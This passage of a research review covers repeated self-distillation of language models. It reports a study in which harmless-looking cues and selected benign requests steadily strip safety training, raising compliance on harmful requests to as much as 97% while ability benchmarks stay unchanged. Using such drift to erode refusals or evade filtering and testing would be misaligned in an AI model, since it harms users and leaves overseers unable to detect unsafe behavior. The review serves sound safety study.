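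| Model and measure | Rate 0.02 | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.10 | Rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new task | +4.0 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| Qwen, general ability | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Ministral, new task | +4.9 | +9.0 | +5.8 | −11.9 |
| Ministral, general ability | −0.07 | −0.53 | −1.00 | −3.27 |

A slowly moving teacher helped both models with little downside. Ministral did worse with a fast-moving teacher than with a frozen one. Qwen's gain at a coupling rate of 0.25 was not statistically significant, and it had some failures that don't show in the medians. At that coupling rate, with the highest learning rate, teacher-written text and forward KL, Qwen was no better on any task than before training, and sometimes worse.

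The largest gains came on tasks that contradict what a model already knows. One task used problems and solutions in base 9, in which 7 + 5 is written 13, with no indication of the base in the problems. Among calculations that were correct in either base 9 or base 10 but not both, Zuin and colleagues counted how many were correct in base 9.

| Qwen2.5-7B | With the full solution | With only the final answer |
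|---|---|---|
| Initial teacher | 18% | 0% |
| Student, frozen teacher | 7% | 0% |
| Student, rate 0.02 | 20% | 1% |
| Student, rate 0.05 | 89% | 0% |
| Student, rate 0.10 | 97% | 3% |
| Student, rate 0.25 | 100% | 3% |

The initial teacher had a base-9 solution in its context but still mostly calculated in base 10. As the student picked up the habit of using base 9, the teacher did too, and the solution then had more effect on the teacher. When the teacher saw only the final answer, it never used base 9 at the start, so repetition had no base-9 calculations to reinforce.

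These shares show which rule the student followed, not how often it was right, and they are the only comparison with the initial teacher. The student's accuracy, which began at 13%, rose by about 13 points with a frozen teacher and by 51 points with a teacher updated at a rate of 0.05. General ability fell by just under three points in both cases, so updating the teacher caused almost no additional loss here. Ordinary training on the solutions raised accuracy by 59 points but reduced general ability by 7.9.

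At a rate of 0.25, the student used base 9 in every calculation where the two bases would give different results, but its accuracy had fallen back to the untrained level or below. A student can therefore learn the behavior its teacher promotes and lose the competence that made that behavior useful. In safety training, the equivalent would be a student that reliably refuses but no longer recognizes which requests are harmful.

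Zuin and colleagues built a small mathematical model to see when updating the teacher during training helps. The more the extra text already helped the first teacher, the less the student gained from updating the teacher, and the lower the best update rate became. Their language models showed a similar pattern. For Qwen, a frozen teacher was already close to the best on tool use and chemistry. By this reasoning, repetition should help a model most when it follows its safety prompt poorly, as EOPSA's smallest teacher did.

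### Students that approached their first teacher

Updating the teacher during training does not always take the student past the initial teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a slowly updated teacher by default. On its tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of examples without help and 100% with a matching demonstration in its context. With the same model and data, Zuin and colleagues' best student reached about 69%. A demonstration chosen for each request gives the teacher information that the student lacks, and updating the teacher does not close that gap.

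The student came closer to matching the prompted model when it could learn everything the text contained. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. Before this training, the model answered no questions about the disasters correctly. With the right article in its context, it gave fully correct answers to 91% of questions, while the trained student reached 89% without the article. On questions that required the facts only indirectly, the model with the article scored 100% and the student 98%. The student had little room to do better, because the articles already contained the answers.

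Shenfeld and colleagues also taught one model tool use, science and medicine in turn. It kept its earlier skills as it learned each new one, while a model trained directly on the demonstrations lost them. This result favors repetition, although each stage used new demonstrations instead of the same text again.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teacher, whose context can include feedback such as a program's error messages, improves during training. According to Zuin and colleagues, a teacher updated at a rate of 0.01 outperformed a frozen one in that study, but training diverged when the teacher was always a copy of the current student. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a frozen teacher did better than one updated at 0.05. Zuin and colleagues argue that such results need not conflict, since the best rate depends on the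 task, the model and the extra text given to the teacher.

PolicyAlign also updated its teacher, at a rate of 0.01. This was slower than any nonzero rate that Zuin and colleagues tried, so the updates may well have helped its students outperform the prompted model.

### A safe model that became unsafe

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) that repetition can also remove a model's safety training, even when the extra text looks harmless. They trained the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 on 20 harmful requests. Before this training, both models refused all 20 or answered them safely.

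The extra text was a short cue, the same for every request. The cues included "Excellent", "I like Owls" and, as a control, "Do not help with my request". At each step, the model produced one answer and learned to behave without the cue as it did with the cue. The updated model then served as both teacher and student for the next step, which corresponds to α = 1.

The researchers tested the models on another 440 unsafe questions, taken from SORRY-Bench. When the teacher wrote the answers (off-policy) and the cue was "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89%. When the student wrote the answers (on-policy), compliance rose less, but the increase was still large. "Excellent" raised it to between 47% and 57%, and "I like Owls" raised Qwen3's to 73%.

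With the control cue, "Do not help with my request", harmful behavior fell or stayed close to its initial level. For every cue, the researchers reported the training epoch with the most misalignment on a separate set of questions, so the figures for "Excellent" show how bad the damage can get rather than a typical result. Reporting the worst epoch also makes the control result more convincing, because even that epoch was no worse than the original model.

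Two further controls suggest that the moving teacher caused the rise in compliance. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher frozen, compliance did not rise. When they trained the original models directly on the first teacher's 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly, so those answers were harmless as training data. Compliance rose only when a model kept producing new answers under the cue and learning from them.

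The harmful requests made the effect easier to produce but were not essential. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after off-policy training with "Excellent".

| Training requests | Qwen3 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 99% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Specially selected harmless requests | 83% | 70% |

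Training only on randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models unsafe. The result in the last row depends on requests that the researchers selected because training on them was likely to increase compliance. It shows that filtering out harmful content cannot guarantee safety, but it does not show that ordinary training data would make a model unsafe.

Compliance rates also overstate how harmful the answers were. On StrongREJECT, which scores the harmfulness of each answer, the Qwen3 model from the last row scored only 24%, compared with 83% compliance on SORRY-Bench. The increases in harmfulness were still serious for both models, and the one trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests rose from 11% before training to 52%.

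In a more realistic version, another model played a friendly user who was instructed to welcome refusals and never push for an answer. Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy setup, the simulated user had to respond positively to whatever the model wrote, so it praised refusals at first and unsafe answers once they appeared. Real users might object to some of those answers, but a product that learns from approval could have a similar weakness.

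Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the change, because the misaligned models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions. EOPSA's refreshed teacher, by contrast, improved safety, but reasoning declined.

### Small shifts in the first few tokens

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, and that repeating the distillation amplifies the change. They measured the KL divergence between the original Qwen3 model and the model in training at each position in the answer. The divergence grew as training continued and was concentrated at the start of the answer. Safety training also acts mostly on the first few tokens, so small changes there can undo much of it. A cue that asks for refusal would instead strengthen refusals that were already likely.

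This explanation fits the result with the frozen teacher, which can pass on the small shift only once. It also fits the finding that harmful behavior increased more in larger models, across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Harmful behavior fell in the smallest model, while the largest model's scores rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. Larger models respond more strongly to text in their context, so each round has more to amplify. Part of the trend may simply be due to the smaller models starting out more compliant, which left them less room to get worse.

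The same sensitivity makes self-distillation more useful. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method scored below ordinary training at 3 billion parameters, but four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore be helped more by good text and also harmed more by bad text.

The hypothesis doesn't explain why the models became more compliant, and the measurements show only where they changed. Before training, "Excellent" and "I like Owls" either left the models' compliance unchanged or reduced it. If each round had simply repeated the cue's initial effect on refusal, the models should have stayed as safe as they were or become safer. Either the effect reversed as the models changed, or the cue was changing something else that later affected the overall refusal rate.

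The evidence also covers only a few cues and two families of open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not claim to have established what causes the effect. They leave for future work whether it occurs when a developer repeats self-distillation to improve a useful skill such as programming.

Learning from user feedback can also fail to help. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening et al., 2026) used self-distillation to align models from their conversations with users. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose simulated users follow a similar design, describe the resulting gains in alignment as limited. They suggest that self-distillation may be more likely to damage alignment than to improve it. The gains from EOPSA and PolicyAlign are evidence against that as a general rule, but both gave the teacher explicit safety instructions.

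### Collapse from repeated self-training

*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes how a model trained repeatedly on its own text can end up writing nonsense or repeating the same words. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued training long enough, their models also broke down, for example by echoing the cue. They excluded any model with more than 5% broken answers, so the unsafe behavior appeared while the models were still coherent.

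Sampling alone can reduce variety. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and each new model trains on ten answers from the previous one and reproduces their proportions exactly. The refusal rate will drift by chance until either all ten answers are refusals or none are, after which it can no longer change. The final model will always refuse in 90% of such runs and never refuse in the other 10%.

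The average refusal rate over many runs stays at 90%, so this process does not favor harmful answers and cannot explain a rise in compliance from 31% to 97%. But it can turn a random error into a systematic one, which filtering and voting can no longer remove. Training on the teacher's full probabilities reduces this risk because those probabilities include answers that a small sample would miss.

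### Why some rounds help and others harm

The clearest difference is whether the extra text includes guidance on what to do. EOPSA's note specified whether to refuse, and the base-9 solutions showed the method to learn. "Excellent" contained no guidance about harmful requests. In the experiment with cues, the training loop and the 20 requests were the same for every cue, but compliance rose with all of them except the text with an instruction to refuse. This is the best evidence that repetition is not harmful in itself.

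The coupling experiments show that relevant text is not enough if the teacher is updated too quickly. The teacher then picks up the student's recent mistakes before training can correct them, and passes them back to the student. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a teacher that combines the current model with the initial one, which keeps part of the target fixed. A frozen teacher protects most against drift, but it also prevents any gain from repeating the distillation.

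Repeated distillation tended to weaken qualities that the added text did not address. With EOPSA's note about refusal, reasoning declined. With worked solutions for one task, general ability declined. With the cue "Excellent", which addressed nothing in particular, the models lost their safety but kept their mathematical ability. After every round, a developer should therefore test for more than the behavior being trained, because the first few rounds may look harmless.

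None of these experiments repeatedly distills a deployable safety prompt and compares the result with a frozen teacher. The control cue "Do not help with my request" comes closest because it was fixed and concerned refusal. But the cue was an instruction to refuse everything, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure how often the resulting models refused harmless requests.
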